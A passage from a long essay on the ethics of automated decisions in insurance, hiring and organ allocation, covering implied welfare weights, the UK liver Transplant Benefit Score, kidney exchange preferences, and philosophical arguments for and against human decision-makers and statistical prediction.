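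Hu and Chen prove that the decisions of any classifier (software that sorts people into categories) are the best possible for some set of weights on people's welfare. The system allocates a benefit as if its developers had chosen those weights. When the benefit can be divided, each person's implied weight is inversely proportional to what they would gain from a little more of it. If two people get the same amount and one would gain four times as much from the next dollar, her implied weight is a quarter of the other person's.

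This is useful for criticising a system, but it requires an estimate of how much each person gains. When decisions are yes or no, many sets of weights also fit the same results. An auditor can rule out some claims about whose interests a system serves, but usually cannot recover the exact weights.

### Why a fairer rule can be worse for everyone

Most research on fair software instead defines fairness statistically, according to *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021). Developers compare groups, such as men and women, on some measure and limit the difference between them. One common measure is equality of opportunity, under which qualified people in each group should have the same chance of acceptance.

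Limiting the difference in outcomes between groups does not prevent both groups from ending up worse off. For example, an insurer might approve 40 of 100 requests from men and 30 of 100 from women, all for necessary treatment, and then adopt a new rule that approves only 25 of the men's requests and 22 of the women's. The gap would fall from 10 percentage points to 3, but 23 more patients, 15 men and 8 women, would go without treatment.

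Hu and Chen prove that this can happen when developers train a real classifier. They studied support vector machines, which draw a boundary between people to accept and people to reject. As developers tighten the fairness limit, the boundary moves. A small move may make the classifier fit its data less well without changing anyone's result, which hurts the developer and helps nobody. A larger move may cause someone to be rejected without causing anyone else to be accepted. On a standard dataset with men and women as the groups, they found that some fairness limits could be loosened in a way that benefited someone and harmed nobody.

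Hu and Chen conclude that developers should not always prefer the fairer classifier. This is weaker than saying that fairness constraints usually do harm. They also measure a group's welfare by how many of its members the classifier accepts, which makes most sense when more acceptances are possible. An employer with 100 places will fill all 100 whichever classifier it uses, so if one group gets fewer places, another gets more. The result is more relevant to insurers, who can refuse more people in every group.

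The economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe argue, as summarised in *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021), that fairness measures usually compare people of equal "merit", where merit is whatever serves the decision-maker's objective. Such measures can therefore leave existing inequality alone or reinforce it. The care-management software, for example, treated Black and White patients alike if they were going to cost the same. Kasy and Abebe propose asking how a system changes inequality, and whose welfare would have to matter most for its decisions to make sense. The second question is about power, because the answer will often be the organisation that bought the system.

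### Livers, kidneys and published weights

Few insurers or employers would want to publish how much weight they give to each person's welfare, but in organ allocation a public body has to explain why one patient gets a liver and another does not.

Health economists often measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in poor health as a fraction of 1. A treatment that gives someone four more years at a quality of 0.5 produces two QALYs, as does one that raises the quality of four years from 0.5 to 1. The measure makes very different treatments comparable, but it can assign less value to the same extra years when a disabled person receives them. *Access to Transplantation and Transplant Outcome Measures (ATTOM)*, the protocol for a British study, describes a plan to propose ways of including quality of life in organ allocation.

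Britain's current liver score counts only length of life. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that the health service considered. Under "need", the liver goes to the patient likely to die soonest without it. Under "utility", it goes to the patient who would live longest after the transplant. Under "benefit", it goes to the patient who would gain the most extra life. The made-up patients below show how each goal can lead to a different choice.

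| Patient | Expected days of life without the liver | Expected days with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 100 | 900 | 800 |
| Eric | 1,200 | 1,700 | 500 |
| Faye | 400 | 1,500 | 1,100 |

Dora is selected if the rule is based on need, Eric if it is based on utility, and Faye if it is based on benefit. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that compared these three approaches with the system Britain had at the time, in which transplant units chose among their own patients. In the simulation, allocation by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the population the most years of life.

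In 2018 the public body NHS Blood and Transplant adopted benefit as its goal in allocating livers. Its Transplant Benefit Score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. The score is the patient's predicted survival over the next five years with the donor's liver, minus their predicted survival over the same period without it. The patient with the highest score in the country is offered the liver, and their doctors decide whether it is suitable.

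The score strongly favours older people, even though it counts a day of life the same for every patient. Among 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, those aged 60 or over were no sicker on standard measures than those aged 25 to 49, but their median score was 1,317 days, compared with 706. Almost all of the difference came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older patients and 861 for the younger ones. Predicted survival after a transplant was nearly the same, at 1,599 days for the older patients and 1,573 for the younger ones.

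Those last two figures are close because the score leaves out any survival beyond five years, or about 1,826 days. Suppose a 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 35 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live one year without it and 15 with it. The younger patient would gain 32 years and the older one 14. But within the five-year limit, the younger patient gains two years and the older one four, so the older patient gets the liver.

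In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleagues argue that some younger patients seem unable to get a liver from the national scheme however ill they become. They present the case as an example of seemingly minor technical choices having life-or-death effects. TechInformed, citing a BBC report, said younger patients waited on average 156 days longer than those over 60. Patients can still get a liver outside the scheme, which covers only livers from donors whose brains have died, about half of the supply. Most of the rest go to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient.

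There are arguments for the score. A patient with 263 days to live has a more urgent claim than one with 861, and after the scheme began, waiting-list deaths fell in the short term and death rates became more equal across age groups. Longer-range predictions are also less reliable, and a longer horizon would not necessarily put the youngest first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* estimated gains of 4.93 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.43 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.30 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.67 for those aged 70 or over. That method also has a cut-off, so it probably understates what the youngest would gain.

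The patient groups' *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), published by the charity PSC Support, asked for more weight on years gained beyond the five-year limit. PSC is a liver disease that doctors typically diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties. A review committee's draft report of September 2025 went further, proposing a score based on need, including quality of life where possible, and an end to the unadjusted use of age. PSC Support's response, *NLOS*, backed these proposals and also supported an appeals process and a tool for calculating a patient's score. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reported that by December 2025 the committee had finished its work and the scheme was moving to implementation.

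The time limit on counting life gained can change which age group a transplant rule favours. According to Stanford HAI, a university research institute, the American transplant network began rewriting its kidney rules in 2003, in a process that included several public debates. A 2008 proposal to maximise years of life gained would have consistently favoured younger recipients. The British liver score also tries to maximise life gained, but its five-year limit makes it favour older patients.

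### Asking the public

Another way to choose the weights is to ask people. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. Some patients have a friend or relative who is willing to donate a kidney but is not a match. A kidney exchange finds patient-donor pairs who can swap donors, and its software searches for the combination of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney. Often several combinations help the same number of patients, and the software has to choose among them.

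The researchers asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, in how much they drank and in whether they had another health problem. A statistical model estimated a weight for each type of patient from these choices, and the exchange software used the weights to break ties. Limiting the weights to breaking ties is sensible because it means the public's preferences never reduce the number of transplants.

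The weights can still decide who gets a kidney, and the public may be wrong, for example about whether a patient's drinking should count against them. People also disagree, and averaging their views can hide those of a large minority. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) therefore proposes learning the range of people's views and drawing a set of weights from that range each time the software runs. Minority views then have some influence, but a patient's chances depend partly on whose values the software happens to draw.

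### Whose welfare counts?

Everyone waiting for a liver is a patient of the same health service, so the formula should clearly count everyone's welfare. It is less clear that a hiring rule should count the welfare of rejected applicants. An employer that counts only its losses from bad hires will reject too many applicants it is unsure about, much like the insurer that counts only appeals.

The comparison with insurance is limited, because counting the harm of rejection does not increase the number of jobs. A strictly utilitarian employer would also have to prefer whoever needed the salary most, which few people would call fair. It seems more reasonable to choose applicants on ability and to consider their welfare when designing the hiring process. For example, an employer can avoid demanding hours of unpaid tests from people with almost no chance of being hired, and can check whether a threshold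 excludes people who would do the job well.

Wrongful rejections reduce applicants' welfare more when many employers use the same software. Someone whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere, but a fault in shared software can exclude the same person everywhere. No single employer would include this harm when setting its threshold, because each is responsible for only one of the rejections. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) argues that no set of algorithms should severely limit people's access to opportunity.

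People have long disagreed about whether insurance premiums should depend on each person's own risk. Under actuarial fairness, each person's premium matches their expected cost, while under solidarity, people share the cost whatever their risk, often equally or according to income. Suppose 100 people face a possible medical bill of $50,000. Ninety have a 1% chance of getting the bill and ten have a 20% chance. Leaving out administration and profit, actuarially fair premiums are $500 for the low-risk group and $10,000 for the high-risk group. If everyone pays the same, the premium is $1,450.

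The case for actuarial fairness is strongest when people can control their risk and are free to leave. A careful driver may reasonably object to paying for a reckless one. If a competitor offers the low-risk people insurance for $500, they will switch, and the remaining ten will have to pay $10,000 each anyway. Solidarity therefore usually needs compulsory membership, subsidies or a ban on pricing by health.

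The case for solidarity is strongest when the risk comes from bad luck, such as an inherited disease, and it becomes more pressing as software improves. More accurate predictions can help an insurer approve fewer unnecessary treatments and refuse fewer necessary ones. But when insurers use the same predictions to set premiums, they divide people into ever finer groups. If the software can predict with certainty that someone will fall ill, that person must pay the whole cost in advance and no longer has insurance in any useful sense.

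The choice also affects whether a target variable counts as biased. Medical costs are the right thing to predict if the aim is an actuarially fair premium, but they are a badly biased target if a hospital uses the prediction to find the people who most need care.

### What resists measurement

PSC patients describe their time on the waiting list as "years lost" and "just existing". Britain's liver score leaves this out because it measures only days alive. The review committee and PSC Support both want to include quality of life, and both accept that validated tools for measuring it in this setting are lacking. Other harms are even harder to quantify, such as the humiliation of an unexplained rejection or the fear of waiting for an insurer's decision.

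Leaving such a harm out of the formula gives it a weight of zero, which few people would choose on reflection. A precise but invented number is not much better, since it may look like a measurement. A range can often be used instead. Suppose people agree only that wrongly refusing a treatment does between $20,000 and $60,000 of harm, and that wrongly approving it costs $10,000. The threshold for approval then lies between 0.14 and 0.33. An insurer can approve every claim above 0.33, refuse every claim below 0.14, and have a person judge those in between. People who disagree about the exact harm can still agree that a threshold of 0.8 is too high.

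Even quantities that seem factual may be uncertain. Nobody observes how long a patient who received a liver would have lived without it, so the British score must estimate this from other patients. The British Liver Trust says that prediction is the main challenge for all three goals, and that benefit is the hardest to check.

### Who may set the weights?

A statistician can calculate the threshold once the harms are known, but that skill gives them no special authority to decide how much a patient's pain matters. Hu and Chen think their approach is especially useful where a government allocates the benefit, because a government can justifiably compare one person's welfare with another's. A private insurer or employer has a stake in the result.

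According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), an advisory group agrees Britain's rules for allocating donor livers, and annual meetings with patient groups have discussed the principles behind them. Senior staff make the final decisions. Patients can challenge the published rules, though they may not get a quick remedy. In 2025, PSC Support complained that agreed changes to the scheme had waited more than five years to be implemented, and it asked for computer systems that could keep up with the committee's decisions.

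Patients have less information when a private insurer keeps its threshold secret. A regulator could ask for the threshold and for the insurer's estimate of what an unnecessary approval costs. With a threshold of 0.8 and a cost of $10,000, the regulator could calculate that the insurer values the harm of a wrongful refusal at $2,500, and require a lower threshold if that figure is indefensible.

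## What are the moral arguments for a human decision-maker?

Many people would object if no person considered their insurance claim, even if the insurer's threshold gave proper weight to patients' pain and its software estimated their needs accurately. Some expect a person to notice things that the software misses. Others think the insurer owes them a human decision even if the software would make fewer mistakes.

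The most thorough critique of these views is Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, points out that people already shape every automated decision when they choose what the software predicts and which data it learns from. A demand for a human decision therefore has to be a demand that a person exercise judgement after the software has classified someone. Huq writes about governments, so not all of his objections apply to employers and insurers.

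Huq takes a hard case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it.

### Individual justice

Aristotle thought that general rules could not settle every question about human behaviour correctly. Legal philosophers have developed this into the idea of individual justice, which the Oxford computer scientist Reuben Binns uses to defend human judgement. The argument runs roughly as follows:

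1. Justice requires judging people on their own circumstances, not on how similar people behaved.
2. A predictive model judges people by how similar people behaved.
3. A human can consider facts and reasons that the model leaves out.
4. So individual justice requires human judgement.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this kind of justice. Binns's earlier paper, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), explains why better software does not easily solve the problem. Suppose two job applicants have the same qualifications and the same eleven-month gap in their work history. One was caring for a dying parent and the other was travelling. If the employer's data records only the length of the gap, any model that uses it must give them the same score. The employer could add a field for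 the reason, but then the model would treat all carers with otherwise matching records alike. Some researchers try to make models fair to individuals by requiring similar scores for similar people, but Binns replies that such a model still sorts people into groups, though much smaller ones.

One reply is that humans generalise too. A recruiter who thinks well of the carer is relying on what she knows about other carers. Huq adds that governments use population statistics to justify requiring seat belts and vaccines, and that developers can give a machine detailed information about one person. This reply has become stronger since Binns wrote, because a language model can read the applicant's own explanation of the gap without needing a separate field for it. The model still interprets the explanation using patterns in other people's writing, but the recruiter does something similar.

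Generalising is most troubling when the decision is about what someone has already done. Huq borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone in another room can reasonably guess that it is blue now, but only someone looking at it has evidence that would be different if the screen were another colour. Suppose that nine in ten night-shift workers at a warehouse steal stock, and the employer dismisses one of them for that reason alone. She has probably stolen stock, but the employer would have had the same evidence if she had never stolen anything.

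Dismissals of this kind would not deter theft, because workers would face the same risk whether or not they stole. Huq thinks this gives the authorities a reason to want better evidence, but gives the individual no complaint. Yet an honest worker does seem to have a complaint, since nothing she did could have protected her job. But this complaint entitles her only to evidence about herself, which a camera could provide without a human decision-maker.

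Binns also argues that discretion can conflict with consistency and equal treatment, and that organisations may apply it unevenly, giving individual attention to some people and not others. For example, an employer whose recruiters look closely only at applicants who telephone will treat confident people more justly.

The argument still gives an employer good reason to let someone consider facts outside the record. Solove and Matsumi (2024) observe that automated decisions often rely too much on what is easy to quantify, which changes the nature of the decision. They also warn that humans often perform badly when they review a machine's output, so a reviewer who sees only the score and the same fields as the software will do little for individual justice.

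### Dignity

When Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran three experiments on how people judge algorithmic decisions, participants worried about indignity as well as arbitrariness and generalisation. Legal scholars such as Tal Zarsky have raised the same objection. It can be set out in three steps:

1. People should be treated as persons and never merely as objects to be processed.
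2. When software alone dismisses an employee or refuses a patient care, nobody has treated them as a person.
3. So the decision wrongs them, even if it is correct.

The idea of dignity has a basis in Kant's philosophy and some standing in law. In 2006 the German Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision that would have let the state shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances, because the provision treated the people on board as objects and took away their rights. But the word's meaning varies, and Huq cites a survey that found American Supreme Court justices using it in five senses.

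Huq also doubts that human decisions are more respectful than automated ones. In a busy welfare office or court, claimants may have to reveal their failings to a powerful stranger, who judges them in a few minutes and may dislike them for bad reasons. Some people would rather deal with a machine. Users of Woebot, an automated therapist, found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. Welfare claimants, who often feel stigmatised, might likewise prefer to apply to a machine.

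These examples show that a human decision can be degrading, but they do not show that an automated one is respectful. A fair comparison would set a considerate official against a well-designed machine, or a careless official against a badly designed one. But an employer with 10,000 applicants will not give each of them an hour of considerate attention. The alternative to software may be a tired recruiter with a pile of CVs, and applicants lose little dignity if a program sorts the CVs instead.

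In a dismissal, the employer and the employee already have a relationship. Someone who has worked for a company for twenty years can reasonably expect a manager to tell her in person that she is losing her job, explain why, listen to what she says and answer for the decision. A manager could do all this even after relying heavily on software to make the decision.

Huq suggests that the wish for human contact may be a passing custom, and that our children may find automated decisions perfectly sensible. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* similarly suggests that the public may one day call for decisions made by AI. They may be right, but an employer has to respect people according to the customs they live with now, because those customs affect what counts as an insult. Most people would feel humiliated if their employer dismissed them by text, even though a text message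 isn't inherently cruel.

### Role reversal

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, look for a defence of human judgement that would survive even if machines became more accurate. They find it in democratic equality:

1. In a democracy, people who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way.
2. A machine cannot stand trial or suffer the effects of a verdict.
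3. So a machine should not judge people, however accurate it is.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror could one day be the defendant, and knowing this should affect how she judges. That possibility also makes the verdict a form of self-rule, because citizens are applying the law to one another. They accept that robots could be judges once robots can also be defendants.

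Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal matters because of the ends it serves, and that a society with AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. One such end is presumably to stop judges from imposing burdens they will never have to bear. This is a serious danger with human judges, who have their own interests to protect, such as their tax bills or social class. Software has no such interests, although the people who commission it do.

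The argument is also harder to apply outside a courtroom. An insurer's claims doctor may fall ill and need insurance, and most recruiters have applied for jobs. But companies are hierarchies, and a rejected applicant will never judge the recruiter in turn. The insurer's rules may apply to a wealthy executive too, but they have little effect on someone who could pay for any treatment.

However, the people who design a system can be made subject to it. Those who decide how Britain allocates livers might need a transplant themselves. An insurer could handle its directors' claims with the same software, threshold and appeals process as everyone else's. This would give the directors a reason to care about wrongful refusals, and might do more for equality than having an employee approve each refusal.

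### Reasons and a chance to reply

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh starts from what people need in order to look after themselves in large institutions. The argument in *The Right to Explanation* (2021) is about explanations, but with one more step it becomes an argument for human involvement:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to put their case to decision-makers and to adapt their behaviour to the rules.
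2. Opaque decisions seriously threaten this interest in hierarchical institutions that people did not freely choose to join.
3. Explanations would protect the interest at a tolerable cost, so people have a right to them.
4. An explanation is of limited use unless somebody can hear the reply and change the outcome.
5. So a person with the power to change the outcome should be available.

Vredenburgh thinks people are owed both causal and normative explanations. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a back operation. A causal explanation might be that the software found no physiotherapy in the patient's record. A normative explanation might be that the insurer requires six weeks of physiotherapy first because most back pain improves without surgery. If the patient has already had physiotherapy, she can use the causal explanation to get the record corrected. If physiotherapy would make her condition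 worse, she can use the normative explanation to argue that the rule should not apply to her.

Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes how automation had weakened due process protections in American government agencies. People did not get meaningful notice of the reasons for a decision, and the officials who heard their appeals tended to assume that the computer was right, so having a human at the hearing was not enough to protect them. Programmers also changed the rules when they translated them into code, in ways that neither the public nor the courts could review. Citron proposed more transparent systems and structured quality control, in which officials would look for faults themselves instead of relying on claimants to prove them.

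Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people have reason to want are difficult, and perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems. Taylor recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. This may be the best available test of a system as a whole, but it does not help the patient with back pain decide what to put in her letter.

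Huq objects that governments often decide without giving reasons, as when the American Supreme Court declines to hear a case. Huq also argues that automated decisions do have reasons, which people settled when they designed the system, and that the best explanation of a complex model may come from another program rather than a human reviewer. The first objection would justify withholding reasons even from people with a strong claim to them, such as a patient who needs an operation. The other two are more convincing, but they concern who writes the explanation, not who should hear the affected person's reply.

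*Reason giving without reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) describes a plan in Nevada for software to read the transcripts and evidence from unemployment benefit hearings and draft a recommendation with its own analysis. A human referee would review the draft, and sign and issue it if they agreed. The plan was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Claimants would get a human signature, but might have little assurance that the referee had thought about what they said.

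Most of these arguments support appeal more than prior approval. A patient cannot respond to the reasons for a decision until it has been made or at least proposed. A clinician who approves a refusal beforehand may catch errors but has not heard from the patient. Where waiting for an appeal would do serious harm, as with urgent treatment or a dismissal, the organisation should let the person respond before the decision takes effect. Appeals also cannot help people who do not know about an error, such as a woman whose cancer the clinic missed.

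Huq is sceptical even of appeals. Wealth, knowledge and social class may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. Some people whom the system correctly refused will win on appeal, and someone else will lose out. Where the law allows only a fixed list of facts to count, new reasons cannot change the result. If the software ignores something important, the organisation should fix the software for everybody instead of making exceptions for those who complain.

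The record of Medicare Advantage supports part of this. Few patients appeal against a refusal, so a right of appeal does not help most of those refused. But most of those who do appeal win at least in part, and it seems unlikely that most of the successful patients were undeserving. Appeals and system-wide repairs can also work together. Huq accepts that individual reviews may help to diagnose wider faults, and Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest decisions in addition to regulation of the whole system.

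### Responsibility

A responsibility gap is a harm caused by a machine for which no person can fairly be held responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* names the philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow as the main proponents of the idea, and gives the example of a self-driving car that hits someone. Matthias's argument, from 2004, concerns machines that learn:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it.
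2. Neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict what a learning machine will do.
3. So there will be harms for which it is fair to hold nobody responsible.

Matthias thought that society could not realistically give up such machines and would have to face the responsibility gap. He did not conclude that a human should take every decision. His view supports human decision-makers only if we add that somebody should always be answerable for a serious harm, and that the person who approves the decision would be answerable for it.

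The responsibility gap is probably smaller in hiring, insurance and health care than in Matthias's general case. An employer cannot predict which applicants its software will wrongly reject, but it can measure roughly how often the software makes particular kinds of mistake. An employer that knows its software rejects one in twenty good applicants and uses it anyway is responsible for those rejections. Similarly, some Black patients missed out on extra care because hospital software predicted costs instead of illness. Nobody chose those individual patients, but people chose to predict costs, and other people bought the product. A true gap would exist only if an error occurred after everyone involved had taken reasonable care to prevent it. Doctors who work without computers also make blameless errors, and the law can require compensation without blaming anyone.

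One response to the responsibility gap is the principle of meaningful human control, which began in debates about autonomous weapons. It holds that humans, not computers, should remain in control of important decisions and so be morally responsible for them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. The tracing condition requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. According to *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022), the purpose of such conditions is to specify the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps.

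Neither condition requires a human in the loop. The hospital software failed the tracking condition because it responded to patients' likely bills instead of their needs, and the doctors who made the final choice did little to restore control. A system that approves routine insurance claims could meet both conditions without a reviewer if its designers chose a sensible target, tested the system and put a named manager in charge of it.

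A reviewer can even make matters worse. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied high-profile accidents involving complex automated systems and the media coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. According to a summary of Elish's idea by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. That person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

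An insurer could easily shift the blame for its software's errors onto a claims doctor by giving the doctor hundreds of recommended refusals a day. If a patient dies after a wrongful refusal, the insurer can truthfully say that a doctor made the decision. The doctor signed the refusal, but somebody else chose the software, the threshold and the number of cases. Blaming only the doctor would be unfair and would leave the cause of the error in place.

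Responsibility is a good argument for human involvement when the person has real authority over the system, but not when they only sign off on its decisions. A reviewer can fairly be held responsible for a decision if they had enough time and information to judge it and could override the system without being punished. The managers who decide whether reviewers work under these conditions should be held responsible for that choice.

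### Mercy and unforeseen exceptions

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson later connected role reversal with mercy. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), they argue that mercy is central to a humane legal system and that nobody could automate it, even in principle. Put formally:

1. A humane legal system must sometimes show mercy.
2. Mercy depends on judges who could find themselves in the other person's place.
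3. A machine could never be in that place.
4. So a humane legal system needs human judges.

The claim about what mercy depends on is questionable, because a program could reduce penalties when people generally think mercy is appropriate, and the person spared might not care how it was done. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would presumably reply that this is leniency under another rule. They may be right about the word "mercy", but that leaves open the harder question of why a defendant should prefer an unpredictable judge to a predictably lenient rule.

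Huq objects that nobody is entitled to mercy, so the hope for it cannot be the basis of a right. This is a good objection to a right, but a society can have reason to keep mercy possible without owing it to anyone in particular. The greater danger is favouritism, because a manager who can forgive misconduct may forgive people who remind him of himself.

Mercy also applies to a narrow range of cases. It means sparing people a consequence that they deserve, so it fits an employee who stole from the till while her child was ill. A patient whose insurer has refused treatment has done nothing that calls for forgiveness, so mercy is not what he needs. If he has an unusual condition that the insurer did not anticipate when it wrote its coverage rules, he needs the insurer to recognise that its rule does not suit his case.

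*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes a right under which a decision-maker may not presume that a rule learned from data suits the person in question. Before doing harm, the decision-maker must take due care to find out, and the more harm the decision might do, the more confident they must be that the person is not an exception. The right can be violated even if the decision turns out to be correct, or if nobody can ever tell whether it was. For example, a parole board that refuses to release a prisoner cannot observe what he would have done outside, but others can still assess whether the board had good enough grounds.

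This duty applies equally to a machine and to a person using one, so it is not directly an argument for human decisions. Software can partly fulfil it by referring cases unlike any in its training data, but it cannot refer a case because of a fact that nobody recorded. In the data, the applicant who cared for her dying parent may look like any other applicant with a gap in her work history. She needs to be able to explain the gap to a person or program that is allowed to depart from the usual rule.

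### Do these arguments establish a right?

Huq concludes that none of the moral arguments for a human decision-maker justifies a general right to a human decision. Human review costs money and may add more errors than it removes. Huq tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the software could not rely on flawed training data and would have to meet the industry's usual standards. Huq leaves the details of privacy, equality and fair procedure for later work.

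On this view, the question is whether a flawed system classified Catherine Taylor, and the remedy is to repair the system. That would help everyone the fault had affected, including people who never complained. But it might not get Taylor a home in time, and the fault might have stayed hidden if nobody had looked at her case.

Huq also considers the wider effects of requiring human decisions, such as slowing down powerful organisations by making each decision more expensive. An insurer that has to pay a clinician to review every refusal, but no approvals, has a financial reason to refuse less often. Human decisions can also leave room for rules to develop as new cases arise. Huq accepts that these effects may be desirable but thinks other institutions can produce them, and that individuals exercising their rights one at a time are unlikely to restrain a government or a large company.

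Huq's critique works best against a single right to a human decision that covers every case. Huq sets a demanding test by asking whether each argument, taken separately, could justify such a right. A weaker conclusion is easier to defend. For example, an employer might owe a meeting with a person to someone it dismisses, an appeal to someone it rejects after an interview, and neither to the thousands who fail a basic eligibility check. Huq also admits having no complete answer to people who think that a state is legitimate only if it lets citizens take part personally in decisions about them.

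Some people who do not favour machines are also dissatisfied with the existing right to a human decision. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) examines the European version and concludes that it "has failed on all counts", including accuracy and dignity. Adam-Prassl proposes looking beyond humans in the loop for other legal ways to foster human agency.

### Which arguments depend on better decisions?

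Brennan-Marquez and Henderson distinguish arguments about outcomes from arguments about the integrity of the decision itself. Several of the arguments above combine both.

| Argument | Does it depend on the human deciding better? | What it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Individual justice | Partly. The human must notice relevant facts that the software misses, unless being judged on one's own case matters in itself. | Discretion to consider facts outside the record |
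| Dignity | No | A person who explains serious decisions and listens |
| Role reversal | No | Human judges in criminal trials, and designers who are subject to their own systems |
| Reasons and reply | Partly. Appeals must correct more errors than they add, but understanding a decision has value even if it stands. | Explanations and appeals |
| Responsibility | No, but the human must have real control. | Authority for reviewers and accountability for managers |
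| Mercy | No | Some discretion over deserved penalties |
| Unforeseen exceptions | Yes | A way to raise unusual facts before serious harm |

Some arguments for human review depend on people making better decisions than software, and experiments can settle much of the dispute about them. If reviewers rarely notice the carer's circumstances, or notice them but reject good applicants for worse reasons, an employer cannot defend human review by saying that it recognises exceptions. These arguments will also weaken if software gets better at assessing unusual cases.

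More accurate software would not refute the arguments from dignity, role reversal or mercy, but it would increase the harm done by acting on them. Suppose software alone wrongly refuses 20 patients in every 1,000, and software with a human reviewer wrongly refuses 30. Anyone who wants the reviewer for the sake of dignity must justify that choice to the ten extra patients who go without treatment.

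## What are the arguments for leaving the decision to the machine?

Anyone who defends human decisions despite their extra mistakes assumes that software makes fewer. Psychologists began testing this assumption long before machine learning, using formulas simple enough to work out on paper.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts and forms an overall judgement. In statistical prediction, someone puts the facts into a formula or table that treats every case alike. The term "clinical" applies outside medicine too, so a recruiter who weighs up a CV is making a clinical prediction. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two methods, and the experts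 were clearly more accurate in almost none of them.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared experts' predictions with those made by formulas. The formulas did substantially better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, while the other 65 were roughly ties. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

In *Noise*, an article for managers, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) argue that when a formula and human judges are equally accurate, the formula should count as the winner because it is cheaper. That is reasonable if only accuracy and cost matter. But someone who wants a human to decide for the sake of dignity could use the same ties to argue that human decisions are often just as accurate.

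The gap seems to be wider in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 17 studies in which experts and formulas predicted how people would do at work or in education. It measured accuracy by the correlation between the predictions and the results, which is 0 for useless predictions and 1 for perfect ones.

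| What they predicted | Formula | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Academic grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results, such as completing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and in many of the studies they had more information than the formula used. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer hiring 30% of its applicants loses about a quarter of the benefit of its selection procedure if it combines the results by judgement instead of with a formula.

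The evidence for formulas has limits. Some of the studies date from the 1940s, and experts sometimes predicted better. In one study of 38 students, teachers' ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with later results, compared with 0.54 for the formula. When Kuncel and colleagues made the strictest allowance for formulas working less well on new applicants, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, although it never reversed. "Job performance" usually means a supervisor's rating, so a formula that reproduced a supervisor's prejudices would be scored as accurate. A correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about 19% of the variation in performance (0.44 squared), compared with 8% for expert judgement, so even the better method is wrong about a lot of people.

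### Why a formula can beat the expert who supplied its inputs

Suppose a recruiter gives each applicant an overall score after looking at an interview, a test and a work history. An analyst can use her past scores to estimate how much weight she usually gives to each, then build a model that applies those weights strictly to everyone. The model's weights come entirely from the recruiter's own scores, yet Kuncel and colleagues report that such models consistently predict better than the people they are based on.

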